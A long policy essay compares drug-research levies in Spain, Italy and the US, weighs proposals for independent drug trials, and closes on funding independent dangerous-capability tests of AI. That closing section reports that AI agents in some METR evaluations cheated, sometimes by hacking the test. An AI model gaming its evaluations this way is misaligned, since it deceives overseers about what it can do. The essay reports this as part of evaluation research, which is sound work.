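Spain charges drug companies a percentage of their prescription sales and passes most of the money to a public research institute. This levy raises far more than Italy's, because companies' sales are much larger than the promotional spending that Italy taxes. But Spain mixes the money with other public funds, so nobody can say which studies the levy paid for. The United States instead charges health insurers and employers to pay for research that compares treatments.

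### Spain's levy on sales

Spain created its levy in the budget law for 2005, a year after Italy's took effect. In 2009 a national court asked the Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) whether a budget law could contain such a charge. The Constitutional Court ruled that it could in *Sentencia 62/2015, de 13 de abril de 2015* (2015). By then the levy had moved into the ordinary law on medicines.

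Spain's current rules appear in BOE (2015), the official gazette. They apply to companies that make, import or supply medicines and other medical products that pharmacies dispense on a health service prescription. Every four months, each company owes 1.5% of its first €3 million in sales of these products and 2% of the rest, measured at the manufacturer's price. A company that sold €20 million in that period would owe €45,000 on the first €3 million and €340,000 on the other €17 million, or €385,000 in all.

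Spain's health ministry calculates each company's bill from prescription records, which regional health services send it every month and which show what each company has sold. Unlike Italy, Spain does not have to rely on companies to declare their sales, because a company can't easily hide sales from the health system that paid for them.

Spain's national audit court, the Tribunal de Cuentas, found errors in the levy bills when it audited the health ministry's pharmaceutical work for 2014 and 2015. Galicia's health service had reported €21.7 million less in pharmacy sales for the last four months of 2012 than the industry association had. The ministry uses the regional figure when the two conflict, so it may have undercharged companies by up to about €430,000. In another period, it applied company ratings from the wrong year, which overcharged some companies by about €370,000 and undercharged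 others by almost as much. The ministry had no written procedure for the levy, and nobody outside the unit that prepared the bills checked them. However, the auditors found no errors in the payment files they tested.

The ministry also billed companies late. Between 2012 and 2015, it took 178 to 308 days after the end of each period to send them a draft, mainly because the regions were slow to provide their data. After discounts, the levy raised €122.7 million for 2013 and €126.1 million for 2014, about 1.3% of public spending on prescriptions.

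The levy does not cover medicines that hospitals supply, which make up much of the drug market. The auditors mention four hepatitis C drugs on which the health service could spend up to €786 million over three years. If hospitals supplied all of them, a 2% charge would have raised up to €16 million. A draft medicines law would extend the levy to hospital products, according to the trade magazine Pharmatech. In June 2026, the Ministerio de Sanidad's *Proyecto de Real Decreto por el que se regula el procedimiento* (2026) still treated the 2015 law as the one in force.

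### Discounts for companies that invest

Companies can reduce their levy by scoring well in Profarma, a government programme to make Spain's pharmaceutical industry more competitive. The industry, health and science ministries run the programme jointly. The Ministerio de Industria y Turismo's *Resolución de 8 de julio de 2025* (2025) opened the round for 2025 and 2026. A company rated acceptable gets 5% off its levy, a good one 10%, a very good one 15% and an excellent one 25%. Companies in the top two grades can get another 10% off by joining other firms and research centres in basic or preclinical research.

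An excellent rating cuts €96,250 from the bill of the company that owed €385,000. The extra 10% discount would bring the bill down to about €250,000, if both discounts apply to the original amount.

The discounts divert part of the levy from research to industrial policy, although they don't give companies any say over public research. Italy's deduction for promotional staff similarly favours companies that employ sales representatives. A country that wanted both research and investment could collect the full levy and pay for investment incentives separately, which would at least show what each one costs.

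It is also unclear how much of the money really comes from companies. The Spanish state pays for the drugs, so a charge of 2% on sales works much like a 2% discount, and the Constitutional Court has called it one. Taxpayers end up funding the research if companies can negotiate higher prices to make up for the charge; otherwise the companies' owners do. The levy accounts show only how much companies hand over, not whether they recover it through higher prices.

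### How much reaches independent trials?

Spanish law requires the levy to first provide enough money for the country's clinical research needs, through the Instituto de Salud Carlos III (ISCIII), the national health research institute. The rest goes to health policy, training for health professionals and public education about medicines.

In practice, since July 2013, ISCIII has received the levy money from the first eight months of each year, and the health ministry has distributed the money from the last four. The auditors could not find out who made this rule and found no document recording it. ISCIII received €88.2 million (71% of the levy) for 2013 and €83.3 million (66%) for 2014. Both amounts are well above what Italy's whole levy raises.

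The Ministerio de Sanidad's *Marco de aplicación de la disposición adicional sexta del texto refundido* (2021) describes how the ministry planned to use its share, about €48 million that year. Some of the projects had little to do with research, such as electronic prescriptions and the recruitment of bone marrow donors. Others dealt with the same problem as independent trials. One taught health workers to read drug studies critically, another helped doctors stop unnecessary prescriptions, and a third paid for a database on how well expensive drugs work in ordinary care. It is unclear how much these projects achieved. Auditors who examined earlier years found that the ministry did not review the regions' reports on their work or consider them when dividing the next year's money.

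ISCIII's revenue budget for 2023 (*Presupuestos Generales del Estado*) includes €75 million from "private companies" out of a total of €487.5 million. This is presumably the levy, although it is not labelled as such. The amount is lower than expected, because if the ministry's €48 million was a third of the levy in 2021, ISCIII's two-thirds would have been about €96 million. ISCIII may have budgeted cautiously, or the split may have changed.

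Only a small part of ISCIII's spending goes to the kind of study that AIFA funds. ISCIII (2024) reports awarding €14.8 million for independent clinical research in 2023 and €18.8 million in 2024. Even if the levy had paid for all of the 2023 awards, they would have used only a fifth of the €75 million. The 2024 awards made up 6% of ISCIII's €296 million in grants that year. Its largest call provided €89 million for 580 general health research projects, and another €51.5 million paid for research staff. Much of that work would not involve testing a drug.

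ISCIII's *Presentacion AES 2024* lists the independent trials as funded from the state budget. ISCIII receives both levy money and ordinary public funds, so the levy may have helped pay for the trials indirectly.

### What the Spanish trials can study

Under the rules of its 2020 call, ISCIII's director issues the calls and makes the awards. Companies can't apply. BOE (2020) limits that call to accredited research institutes, public health bodies, non-profit providers that work with the health service, and a national research network called CIBER. ISCIII's *El Consejo de Ministros aprueba la convocatoria de ensayos clínicos independientes* (2020) announced €18.9 million for studies of drugs without commercial interest and of advanced therapies (treatments based on genes, cells or tissues). The 2024 awards totalled almost the same amount.

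By 2024, ISCIII excluded any drug that was still under patent or data protection and had only one seller. This is a sensible way to avoid spending public money on research the seller could fund itself, and it directs the money to older drugs.

But Spain's exclusion is too broad. Suppose a patented cancer drug costs the health service €50,000 per patient a year, and doctors suspect that half the dose would work as well. The exclusion appears to rule out a trial to test this, although a favourable result would save the health service €25 million a year, at the manufacturer's expense, for every 1,000 patients who could take the lower dose. Italy's 2018 call, by contrast, specifically invited comparisons between expensive drugs. Spain could still avoid subsidising companies if it excluded only studies that might expand a patented drug's sales.

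The scoring could also be clearer. ISCIII's *Criterios de evaluación AES-LEIS 2025* (2025) combines the absence of commercial interest and the use of novel drugs or technologies in one criterion worth up to 10 points. A trial of a cheap old medicine would do well on the first part but badly on the second.

### The American fee on health insurance

The American fee helps fund the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which supports research comparing how well different treatments work. Insurers pay the fee on the policies they issue, and employers pay it if they cover their workers' medical costs themselves instead of buying insurance. A drug company would therefore owe the fee only as an employer.

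The US tax authority, the IRS, sets out the rules for this fee in *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee (IRC 4375, 4376, and 4377)*. For policy years ending between October 2025 and September 2026, the fee is $3.84 per person covered. A worker and a child on the same policy count as two people, so an employer that covers 5,000 workers and 7,000 of their relatives through a self-insured plan pays $46,080. The fee raises $384 million for every 100 million people it applies to. It does not apply to Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes for older and poorer Americans, or to policies that cover only dental or eye care.

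The fee began at $1 and rose to $2 the following year. Since then the government has adjusted it each year for projected growth in national health spending per person. One such adjustment raised it 11%, from $3.47 to $3.84 (IRS, 2025). The fee has risen by an average of 5.6% a year since it reached $2, without Congress having to vote on each increase.

Insurers and drug companies have different interests in research. An insurer saves money if a trial shows that an old drug works as well as an expensive new one, so a study it controlled might be biased in favour of the cheaper treatment. Putting the fees into a fund for a separate institute reduces that risk, just as pooling drug companies' money does.

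### Promotion, sales or people?

The table compares the American fee with the two European levies.

| | Italy | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Drug companies | Suppliers of drugs and medical products | Health insurers and self-insured employers |
| What they pay on | Promotional spending, minus staff costs | Prescription sales through pharmacies | People covered |
| Rate | 7% | 1.5% to 2%, before discounts | $3.84 per person a year |
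| Who works out the amount | The company | The health ministry | The insurer or employer |
| Money raised | €47.5 million (2025) | €126.1 million (2014) | $384 million per 100 million people |
| Research body | AIFA | ISCIII | PCORI |
| End date | None | None | Policy years ending before October 2029 |

Sales are the best base for a levy that has to raise a lot of money. To collect €126 million, Italy would need to charge about 19% of the promotional spending it now taxes, and more if companies responded by cutting that spending. A small percentage of sales can raise the same amount. Where a public health service buys the drugs, the government also has its own record of the sales.

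A charge on sales applies equally to heavily advertised and unadvertised drugs, so it lacks the counterbalance to promotion that Italy's levy was meant to provide. But that counterbalance is weak, and if the main purpose is to pay for research, it does not make up for the Italian levy's lower revenue and reliance on companies' own declarations.

Charging for each insured person makes income easy to predict, because a new drug or an expired patent does not change the number of people covered. It also avoids tying research funding to drug sales. The drawback is that the fee is the same for a basic policy as for a generous one. Insurers and employers may pass it on through higher premiums or lower pay, although at $3.84 a year few people would notice. The fee is a reasonable way to fund research, but the drug industry doesn't pay it.

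### Can a permanent institute avoid Italy's delays?

ISCIII awards grants every year, and it held funding rounds for independent trials in 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025. AIFA issued a general call in 2018 and not another until 2025. A research institute has good reason to keep calls on schedule, since awarding grants is one of its main jobs. AIFA has to divide its attention between research and drug approvals, prices and safety.

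The comparison does not prove that an institute would have prevented the Italian delays. ISCIII also has far more money from other sources, and its trials are part of a larger annual programme, so they might have continued without the levy. Still, a country that already has such a programme would be wise to use it, because adding a trials call to an existing schedule is easier than asking a regulator to run an occasional one.

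The drawback of Spain's approach is that the levy money is hard to trace. AIFA's accounts show how much money from each call remains unspent, which is how outsiders know about the delays. ISCIII can move levy money into a large budget and spend it promptly without showing whether it paid for an independent trial or something else. It could solve this by publishing a short annual account of its levy income and the grants it funded with that money.

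Mixing the money also makes it easier for a government to replace ordinary research funding with the levy. If ISCIII receives €80 million from companies and the state cuts its own contribution by €80 million, research gains no money. ISCIII's grants fell from €296 million in 2024 to €191.8 million in 2025 after special European funds ran out, according to its *Memoria Anual 2025*. Its 16 regular calls grew by about 11% over the same period, from €173 million. A reader cannot tell from these changes whether the levy added to research spending or replaced some of it.

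### Should the money have an end date?

The American fee lasts only as long as Congress renews it. It originally covered policy years ending before October 2019. On 20 December 2019, President Trump signed a ten-year extension that applied retroactively, so the fee continued without a break. The last payments under the current law will be due in July 2030.

An end date makes politicians decide whether a programme is still worth paying for, but it also creates a problem for long trials. AIFA's early rare disease projects took a median of 74 months from contract to publication. An American study that began in January 2027 and took as long would be published in March 2033, well after the last payment. The fund therefore has to reserve enough money to finish the studies it has started, or stop funding long ones as the end date approaches.

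The Italian and Spanish levies have no end date, which suits long trials better. But a permanent levy can continue for years without anyone checking its results. A scheduled independent review would provide some of the pressure that an end date does, without threatening studies already under way.

### Which differences come from the design?

Spain and Italy raise different amounts because they levy different things at different rates. There is also good evidence that it matters who collects the money. Before July 2013, companies in Spain paid ISCIII's share directly to the institute, which had no power to force them to pay. It lost €323,000 because it ran out of time to claim the debts. Once the Treasury and tax agency took over, the state collected nearly everything. By March 2016, companies still owed €776,000 from the years before 2015, but firms that were insolvent or closing down owed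 95% of that. The €323,000 loss was small compared with the €87 million that ISCIII received for 2012, but it was easy to avoid.

Differences in the value of the research are much harder to explain. A fair comparison would need to follow Spanish and Italian trials of similar drugs and diseases and record how many finished, published their results and changed treatment, not just the amounts awarded. Even then, some of the difference might come from each country's hospitals and researchers. In 2024, for example, ISCIII awarded €45 million to hospital units that help researchers run trials. Those units could make Spanish trials faster however the government raised the money.

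Research from Germany suggests that independent trials can be influential without a levy. *Investigator initiated trials versus industry sponsored trials* found that results from government-funded German trials started by academic researchers appeared in later reviews and treatment guidelines about as often as those from industry trials and from academic trials in other countries. Inclusion in a guideline does not prove that a trial changed what doctors did, and the study did not measure how much each result contributed. Still, the finding is a good reason to judge a levy mainly by whether it pays for useful trials that the government would not otherwise fund.

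## Should companies lose control of the trials that decide whether a drug is approved?

Companies probably shouldn't lose control of all these trials, at least for now. Regulators could instead require an independent group to run at least one of the large trials behind each new drug, a smaller change that has better support. Critics have good evidence that companies influence the published research on their drugs, but much less evidence that taking every approval trial away from companies would lead to better decisions at a reasonable cost.

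The Italian fund pays for additional studies without changing company trials. Some reformers want to change the trials themselves. Under most of their plans, the company would still own and sell its drug, but someone else would test it.

### Who would pay, and who would run the trials?

Under the simplest plan, which Rodwin proposes in *Independent Drug Testing to Ensure Drug Safety and Efficacy* (2015), a company would still pay for the Phase II and III trials of its own drug. A federal agency such as the NIH would choose researchers to design and run the trials, and the FDA would judge the results. Before a trial began, outside experts would review the trial plan and the public could comment on it. Rodwin does not settle who would own the data.

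In 2004 Marcia Angell, the former *New England Journal of Medicine* editor, proposed an Institute for Prescription Drug Trials within the NIH. As Rodwin describes it, every drug company would pay the institute a percentage of its revenue, and university researchers would run the trials. The institute and the researchers would own the data. The results would be public, and the FDA would rely on them when deciding whether to approve a drug.

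Lewis, Reichman and So (2007) treat trial results as a public good, because one person can use them without leaving less for anyone else. They want a public testing agency, funded by a tax on the industry, general taxes or both. It could employ its own scientists or award contracts to organisations with no ties to drug companies. Companies would still pay a significant part of the cost, to discourage them from submitting every weak candidate, and the state would pay a larger share for more promising drugs. The plan gives no percentages, but on a $20 million trial, for example, the state might pay $16 million for the first treatment for a fatal disease and only $4 million for another blood pressure pill.

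The economist Dean Baker would also take away companies' choice of which drugs to test. In *The Benefits and Savings from Publicly-Funded Clinical Trials of Prescription Drugs*, Baker (2008) proposes that Congress pay independent firms to test drugs under contracts lasting 8 to 12 years. These firms would choose drugs according to how much they might improve public health. A drug company could argue for its product only in documents that everyone could read online, where the testing firms would also post all their trial data except details that might identify patients. Companies would keep their patents, but Medicare would pay them about 40% less. A company could still pay for its own trial if the testing firms turned its drug down.

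Baker (2016) later suggested a pilot with a more radical condition. Contractors would again choose the drugs and publish all the results, but any drug that won approval would have no market exclusivity, so manufacturers could sell it as a cheap generic from the start.

Twenty-one American and Canadian experts, including Angell, published a broader plan in 2018. They want public health agencies to fund and supervise most trials and to make all trial data public, according to *Doctors in U.S. and Canada launch sweeping pharmaceutical reform proposal* (2018), a press release from PNHP, an American doctors' organisation. A separate public programme would develop drugs without patents, especially for conditions that companies ignore.

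The Italian pharmacologist Silvio Garattini, who served for seven years on the European committee that assesses new drugs, has argued for a more limited change. His 2009 article with Iain Chalmers, reproduced in Science in the net's *Patients and public deserve changes in evaluation of drugs*, proposed that independent scientists run at least one of the pivotal Phase III trials, the main trials on which approval depends. In return, companies could receive longer patents. *Challenges of RCT* (Garattini, 2016) proposed two trials for each application, one run by the company and one independent. *Pharmaceutical Strategy for Europe* (Garattini, Natsis and Banzi, 2021) again called for an independent trial.

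In *Regulation of Clinical Research Sponsored by Pharmaceutical Companies*, Sotelo (2006) proposes placing a council between the company and the researchers. Ten to twelve leading academic institutions would appoint it. The company would submit its trial plan and pay, while the council would set the budget, choose the researchers, analyse the results and become the trial's legal sponsor.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who picks the drug | Who designs and runs the trial | What happens to the data |
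|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodwin | The drug's own company | The company | Researchers whom a federal agency selects | Trial plans public; ownership not settled |
| Angell | All companies, from revenue | Companies seeking approval | University researchers, under a public institute | Institute and researchers own them; results public |
| Lewis, Reichman and So | Industry tax, general taxes or both, plus a share from the drug's company | Companies propose, the state selects | A public agency or its contractors | All results public |
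| Baker | Congress | Contractors | Contractors | All data online |
| The 2018 doctors' plan | Public agencies, for most trials | Not specified | Public agencies supervise | All data public |
| Garattini | Probably the company | The company | Independent scientists, for at least one trial | Researchers own them until publication |
| Sotelo | The company | The company | The company drafts the plan; the council picks the researchers | Council analyses them; results public |

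Some Europeans want a public body to do more than test drugs developed by others. Bersi and Rico (2024) note in *From transparency to public research* that a 2016 European Parliament report on access to medicines proposed a public research platform. In a later report for the Parliament, Italian and Czech academics called for a "European Medicines Infrastructure". Prescrire, an independent drug journal, has published long extracts from that report.

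### Congress has been here before

Most of these ideas are older than their proponents seem to realise. Rodwin found that American senators had heard nearly all of them by 1980. At hearings that began in 1959, Maxwell Finland of Harvard Medical School suggested that the NIH organise drug testing. Senator Estes Kefauver preferred the FDA, but Finland objected that the agency would then have to judge its own research. Other witnesses in the 1960s proposed a common fund to which every company would contribute. Dale Console, a former medical director at Squibb, wanted a central agency to choose the researchers without telling the company who they were.

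Senator Gaylord Nelson put the idea into a bill in 1971 and introduced versions of it in every Congress until he lost his seat in 1980. A National Drug Testing and Evaluation Center inside the FDA would have tested new drugs itself or hired independent organisations to do it. Companies would have paid into a common fund, and the government would have published the methods and results. Companies could still have run their own trials under government rules. The 1971 bill would also have required a new drug to be safer or more effective than those already on sale.

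The head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, opposed the testing centre, telling senators that the government lacked the staff and laboratories, could not match the companies' resources, and might create a stagnant monopoly. The drug industry's association predicted a "drastic slowing down of drug research". The American Medical Association repeated Finland's point about the FDA judging its own work.

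In 1977 a government review panel answered that last objection by recommending that the government hire independent researchers and charge the company for the work, which is essentially Rodwin's plan. Congress did not adopt the recommendation. A milder 1978 bill to create a public centre for some drug research never got out of committee. Congress dropped the subject after Nelson's party lost the Senate in the 1980 election.

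Rodwin blames the drug industry's opposition, which was clearly important. *Economics and industry do not mean ethical conduct in clinical trials* (2013) describes separating companies from trials as simple in concept but politically very unappealing. But Rodwin also reports that the FDA's leaders, the main doctors' association and the New York Academy of Medicine opposed central testing, and that some consumer advocates opposed the 1978 bill. Some of their objections were practical, and a new proposal would still have to address them.

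### Does company control distort approval decisions?

The modern proposals all rest on the same four claims: companies that control trials bias the evidence, disclosure rules do not correct the bias, an independent body would, and the gain would exceed the cost. These claims justify taking over approval trials only if each is true of those trials in particular, not just of drug research in general.

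The link between company control of trials and favourable results is fairly strong, but Oostrom's study of psychiatric drugs traced it mainly to selective publication. Selective publication should matter less for approval, because companies send the FDA full study reports that they do not have to publish. If a company runs four trials and publishes the two that went well, doctors see only those two, but the FDA should see all four.

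But a regulator cannot use a comparison that nobody has made. Garattini and Chalmers complained in 2009 that European law did not require a company to compare its new drug with existing treatments, and Garattini was still asking for a test of "added therapeutic value" in 2021.

Reformers also disagree about how companies create bias. Sotelo thinks companies' trial designs are usually adequate, and that bias starts when the company pays the researcher directly, which turns a scientist into an employee. His council would therefore accept the company's plan but choose and pay the researchers itself. Rodwin would take the design away from the company as well. If the main problem is a weak comparator, Sotelo's council would help only when it had the company's plan reviewed and insisted on changes.

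### Could disclosure do the job more cheaply?

Lewis and colleagues argue that disclosure is not enough, because a company can avoid research that might produce bad news. Rodwin adds that researchers often ignore the disclosure rules. He cites research in which 39% of trials were registered late and only 12% of completed studies had their results posted within a year.

Those poor figures are a better argument for enforcing the rules than for giving up on them. A government that can't make companies post their results would probably find it even harder to take over their trials. Enforcement does seem weak. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust* (2025) cites an analysis in which the FDA rarely took corrective action over problems in trials, and often relied on voluntary steps when it did.

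Closer supervision has reduced careless work before. When the FDA surveyed 155 clinical investigators between 1972 and 1974, 74% had broken at least one legal requirement and 28% had not followed the trial plan. The FDA then set standards for laboratories that tested drugs on animals and began inspecting them. A 1977 study found poor compliance, but by 1979 compliance had reached 88%. Bias is a different problem, though, because a well-kept laboratory can still run a test that favours whoever is paying for it.

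Disclosure can go much further than registering trials and declaring the funder's role. Publishing each patient's data, without names, would let other scientists repeat the analysis. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) recommends releasing all data in real time, greater liability for companies that present data selectively, and safety monitoring that companies pay for but do not run. However, real-time release would unblind a blinded trial if it let patients and doctors see which treatment was working better, so researchers should wait until the trial ends to release the data.

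Even complete openness would not stop a company from testing its drug against a weak comparator, but the regulator could. In his 2012 article, Rodwin described a rule under which experts chosen by the FDA would review a company's trial plan and the agency could order changes. The company would still run the trial, but the FDA could make it test the drug against the best existing treatment at a proper dose.

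Rodwin thinks measures like these would reduce bias without removing it, because the company would still influence the research. He may be right, but nobody seems to have measured how much bias would remain if regulators enforced registration, published the data and approved the comparator. Supporters of taking trials away from companies need to show that this remaining bias is large, since the cheaper reforms could deal with the rest.

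### Would a public body be more impartial?

The advantage of having a public agency choose the researchers is that they no longer have to please the company to get the next contract. Rodwin accepts that this does not guarantee good work, but he points out that the National Cancer Institute managed to monitor the quality of the laboratories it hired.

Because researchers might still want other work from the same companies, Rodwin would give trials only to organisations that earn 40% or less of their research income from drug manufacturers, and would prefer those that earn 10% or less. A university department with $10 million in research income could take up to $4 million from drug manufacturers and remain eligible.

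This limit conflicts with Rodwin's answer to another objection. Schmidt said in the 1970s that there were too few independent laboratories to do the testing, and Rodwin replies that a worldwide industry of contract research organisations now exists. But these firms work mainly for drug companies, so his limit would exclude many of the organisations he relies on. The conflict should ease with time, because a firm that ran trials for the NIH would get a smaller share of its income from manufacturers. A government could start with a looser limit and tighten it over several years, or begin with only a few drugs.

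Replying to Sotelo in *Industry-Sponsored Research*, Mansfield (2006) argued that a single international council would be a monopoly, which might become corrupt or inefficient. If several councils competed for companies' business, they would be under pressure to compromise, as contract research organisations already are. Baker's plan avoids part of this problem. Several contractors would cover overlapping areas, so a drug that one rejected could go to another, but they would compete for government contracts rather than companies' money.

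The conflict Finland described is easier to solve, because the NIH could commission the trials and the FDA could judge them, as Rodwin proposes. AIFA, by contrast, both funds and authorises trials.

Rodwin goes too far when he writes that government agencies have no bias for or against any particular product. A government that pays for drugs saves money when an expensive one fails a trial. This would matter most under Baker's plan, because Congress would pay for both the trials and the Medicare drug programme. The plan's public data and overlapping contractors would make it harder to slant a result, but Congress could still save money by funding fewer trials of expensive drugs.

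Industry could also gain influence over the new agency. Garattini and colleagues note that charges on companies supplied 86% of the European Medicines Agency's budget in 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration received more than $800 million from companies in 2017, according to a member of the group behind the 2018 doctors' plan. That plan would remove this source of influence by funding regulators entirely from public money. Companies could still lobby Congress about the testing agency's budget, as they do about drug prices. The industry spent $171 million on lobbying in a year, according to the same press release.

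Politicians would also gain power over which drugs reached patients. Under Baker's plan, a government that wanted to save money could cut the testing budget, delaying new drugs. Rodwin's plan reduces this risk because the company pays and can demand a trial. It would still need a legal deadline for the agency to choose researchers, or trials could stall as AIFA's calls did.

### What would it cost?

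The total cost of testing might not change much if companies kept paying, but taxpayers would face a large new expense if they paid instead. Baker estimated in 2008 that replacing the industry's trials would cost about $20 billion a year, rising by 10% annually. He expected lower Medicare drug prices to more than cover this, saving a net $50 billion or so over ten years.

That margin is thin. If the trials cost $20 billion in the first year and 10% more each year after that, they would cost about $319 billion over the decade, so lower prices would have to save about $369 billion for a net saving of $50 billion. Baker assumed that prices would fall by 40%. If they fell by 35%, the plan would barely break even, and at 30% it would lose about $42 billion. The calculation leaves out savings to state governments and private patients, which he thought could be much larger.

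The saving also comes from the price cut, not from independent testing. A government that can lower prices could do so and still leave the trials with the companies. Baker replies that paying for trials would compensate companies for their lost revenue. That is reasonable, but it means his figures show whether the government could afford the whole package, not whether independent trials are worth $20 billion a year.

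Lewis and colleagues expect public management to make testing cheaper, because researchers could avoid repeating each other's work and companies would learn sooner which drugs fail. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that the median industry-funded Phase III trial cost $21.4 million in one study, while trials funded by Britain's public health research institute cost £1.3 million on average. But public funders often test familiar drugs in ordinary hospitals, so the gap does not show that they could test a new drug for a tenth of the price.

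Public money is short even for the trials that companies don't want to run. *Strategies to reduce the cancer burden and improve access* (2025) argues that academic researchers should lead more cancer trials, especially trials of lower doses, but warns that current public funding cannot meet the need. Some charities and health insurers have started to fund such trials jointly. If taxpayers also had to pay for approval trials, even less money could be left for these academic trials.

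### Would patients wait longer for new drugs?

Opponents have always predicted that taking trials out of companies' control would cause delays. Rodwin replies that researchers chosen by the NIH have no reason to work more slowly than those chosen by a company, although choosing them might take a little longer. He would also let companies sell a drug without competition for longer, to make up for any lost time. Garattini and Chalmers suggested much the same.

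Longer protection would compensate the company, but not patients who had to wait for the drug. It would also delay cheap generic versions. A deadline would be a better safeguard. For example, the agency could have 90 days to appoint researchers. If it missed that deadline, the company could choose them from an approved list.

The loss of the developer's knowledge is a more serious concern. After years of laboratory work and early trials, a company knows more than anyone else about how its drug behaves. An outside team might choose too low a dose or miss a known side effect. Sotelo's proposal keeps this knowledge because the company writes the first draft of the trial plan. Baker's lets the company submit its evidence, provided it is public. It seems sensible to combine the two. The company would publish its preferred dose and its reasons, and an independent team that chose a different dose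 would have to explain why in public.

These risks also affect investment. Under Rodwin's plan, a company would pay for a trial it did not control and lose the money if a poor design made a good drug fail. Investors might reasonably want a higher return for that risk. Lewis and colleagues argue that public funding would have the opposite effect because it would make drugs cheaper to develop. Both predictions could be right, since the company pays under Rodwin's plan, while the state covers much of the cost under Lewis and colleagues' plan.

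Baker's plan would deliberately discourage drugs that offer no significant advance over existing ones. He notes that the FDA put almost 80% of the drugs it approved between 1990 and 2004 in this category, and he expects contractors to test fewer such drugs. That would save money, but a similar drug can help patients who cannot tolerate the first one, and competition can lower prices. Baker acknowledges both benefits but expects the effect on prices to matter less once prices are already low.

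### A public trial of two eye drugs

CATT, an American trial, shows that public funders can pay for research that a company has no reason to do. It compared ranibizumab (Lucentis) with bevacizumab (Avastin) for "wet" age-related macular degeneration, in which leaking blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Genentech sold both drugs. It had developed ranibizumab for this disease, while bevacizumab was a closely related cancer drug that eye doctors had begun to inject in tiny amounts. A dose of ranibizumab cost about $2,000 and a dose of bevacizumab about $50, according to Kikut (2017).

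Genentech had little to gain from proving that its $50 drug worked as well as its $2,000 one. The National Eye Institute, part of the NIH, instead paid for a $26 million trial comparing them. Researchers randomised 1,208 patients to one of the two drugs, given either every month or only when the disease was active. They later excluded one centre, with 23 patients, because it had seriously broken the trial's rules, which shows that independent trials need inspection too.

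The main measure was how many more letters patients could read on an eye chart after a year. The researchers decided in advance to treat two groups as equivalent if the difference was reliably smaller than five letters, or one line of the chart.

| Treatment | Average gain in letters | Average drug cost per patient in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ranibizumab, monthly | 8.5 | $23,400 |
| Bevacizumab, monthly | 8.0 | $595 |
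| Ranibizumab, as needed | 6.8 | $13,800 |
| Bevacizumab, as needed | 5.9 | $385 |

The two drugs were equivalent when given on the same schedule. They were still equivalent after two years, although patients who received monthly injections of either drug had slightly better vision than those injected as needed.

Safety was less certain. Over two years, 40% of patients on bevacizumab had a serious medical problem, usually one that put them in hospital, compared with 32% on ranibizumab. Kikut's account calls the drugs equally safe, which is too strong. The National Eye Institute's *Avastin and Lucentis are equivalent in treating age-related macular degeneration* (2012) states more cautiously that the trial could not determine whether the drug had caused any particular problem. There are reasons to doubt that it did, since the extra problems were spread across many conditions and patients who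 received fewer doses had more of them. *Bevacizumab and ranibizumab for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* adds that other randomised trials did not find the same excess.

Treating a patient monthly with bevacizumab instead of ranibizumab saved about $22,800 in drug costs in the first year. If the trial led doctors to treat 1,140 more patients that way for one year, the savings would cover the trial's cost. It may not have changed many prescriptions in the United States, where bevacizumab was already the most common treatment. But Maureen Maguire, one of the trial's leaders, told Kikut that it and five similar trials had lowered prices and helped more patients get treatment in other countries.

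CATT is a strong argument for a fund like Italy's, but it is much weaker evidence about trials before approval. Doctors already knew how to use both drugs, and thousands of patients were taking them. Medicare and other insurers paid for most of the ranibizumab used during the trial, which they would not normally do for an unapproved drug. No company had to wait for the result to start selling. The trial was not especially quick or cheap either. The first patient enrolled 13 months after the funding began, the first results took another three years, and the trial cost more than the $21.4 million median for an industry trial.

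The CATT researchers picked out the patients on monthly ranibizumab who would have qualified for the two main trials behind its approval, and compared the results. Patients who met the criteria for one trial gained 9.8 letters in CATT, compared with 7.2 in the earlier trial. For the other trial, the gains were 10.8 letters in CATT and 11.3 in the earlier trial. The approval trials had not exaggerated the drug's benefit, but they had not compared it with the cheap alternative. One drug cannot settle the matter, but in this case the public learned something new because a public body chose the question, not because it ran the trial more honestly.

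### Start with one independent trial for each drug

Garattini's plan would limit most of these risks. If an independent team ran only one of the main trials, the company could still use its knowledge of the drug in the other, and one badly designed trial would be less likely to keep a good drug from being approved. If the company already planned two large trials, the independent team could take over one, so the total cost need not rise much.

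Running company and independent trials of the same drugs could provide the evidence that the debate lacks. The regulator would approve one trial plan for each drug, and the company's team and an independent team would both follow it with similar patients. After several dozen drugs, researchers could compare the two sets of results. If the company trials regularly showed larger benefits, there would be a good case for Rodwin's plan. If the results matched, governments could leave companies in charge of their trials and spend public money on questions that companies avoid. The comparison might underestimate today's bias, because a company that knew about the other trial would have less reason to bias its own, though that would itself be a benefit.

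Lewis and colleagues also want to start with pilot projects, using the drugs that promise the greatest benefits, and evaluate them before expanding. Choosing the first drugs by lottery from all those ready for Phase III would be a fairer test of bias. Otherwise, any difference from ordinary company trials might come from the kind of drug rather than from who ran the trial.

The rule would need exceptions. For a disease with only 200 known patients, two large trials would be impossible, and requiring both could prevent any treatment from reaching those patients. The regulator could then ask for a single trial run by an independent team, with the company's advice made public.

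## Could a similar fund pay for independent tests of dangerous AI capabilities?

A levy on AI developers could fairly easily raise enough money for independent tests, but testers have bigger problems than funding. They generally need a developer's permission to examine a model before its release, and the developer may insist on removing evidence from what they publish. A fund like Italy's would do little about either problem unless a law also gave testers the right to examine the models and report what they found.

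### What the tests measure, and who pays

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone build a biological weapon. Testers give the model a task with a result they can check and the tools it needs, then record how often it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested models on cyber tasks suited to an apprentice. Computer Weekly reported that models succeeded at these tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from less than 10% two years earlier.

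METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates advanced AI, uses longer tasks. In one, an AI agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) has to recreate a complex program without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents can now do this for programs that would take a person weeks. Other tasks included hacking METR's own infrastructure. High scores need careful checking, because in some runs that looked successful the agent had cheated, sometimes by hacking the test.

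Developers test their own models and pay for it themselves. The outside testers get their money from donors or taxpayers:

| Tester | Where the money comes from | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | About $71 million in commitments over six months |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving, an American foundation | A $36 million grant |
| Epoch AI | Donors, including Coefficient Giving | $22.7 million from that foundation in October 2026 |
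| AI Security Institute | The British government | £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised |

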